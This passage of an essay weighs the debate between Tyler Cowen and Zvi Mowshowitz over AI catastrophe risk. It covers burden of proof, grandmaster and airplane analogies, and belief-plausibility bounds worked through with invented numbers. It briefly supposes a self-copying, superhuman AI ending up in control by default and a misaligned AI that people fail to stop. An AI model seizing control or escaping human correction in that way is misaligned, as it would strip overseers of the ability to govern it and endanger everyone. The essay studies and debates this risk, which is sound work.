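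Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Cowen treated catastrophe as one specific scenario among many. He thought that something that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself would end up in control by default, and that only a narrow range of outcomes would then be good for us. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. This analogy is a good answer to the claim that every scenario is unlikely, if AI would have a grandmaster's advantage. The models and journal papers have done least to establish that advantage. Mowshowitz also argued that a true agnostic should expect disaster because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we value. This argument is weaker because developers don't choose arrangements of matter at random.

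Cowen had expected people to ask whether he would board a plane that might not land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, and that if America held back, China might build AI instead. Mowshowitz replied that he would not board a plane with even a 90% chance of landing safely, and would work on airline safety.

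Although Cowen was agnostic about some things, he also made a forecast and recommended a policy, so he owed readers an argument as well. In the same post, he expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". He couldn't predict that the benefits would be larger without being able to foresee the harms.

His agnosticism can be consistent with his request for a model, because a person with no forecast can reasonably ask someone who announces 80% or 99% to explain the number. But the two conflict if he would reject any model on the ground that nobody can see that far ahead, since the worriers could then never meet the request.

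How much each side has to prove should also depend on what it wants done. A case for stopping AI development for years needs to be much stronger than a case for making companies record incidents. Some sceptics in the forecasting study already thought the risk high enough to act on. One saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%.

An agnostic can also build a formal model. In May 2026 CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, published a brief on mathematical methods for situations where ignorance matters more than chance. If a die has one side known to have a star, two known to be blank, and three unseen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which one of these methods calls Belief, and at most 4/6, which it calls Plausibility.

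Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agnostic's evidence gives 20% support to the claim that advanced AI will be misaligned and 30% to the claim that it won't, and leaves 50% open. Misalignment has a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 70%. If the evidence on whether people would fail to stop a misaligned AI gives the same percentages, and is independent of the first, the range for both happening is 4% to 49%. Cowen could fairly use a result like this against someone who claims 99%, but not to call the danger a distant possibility.
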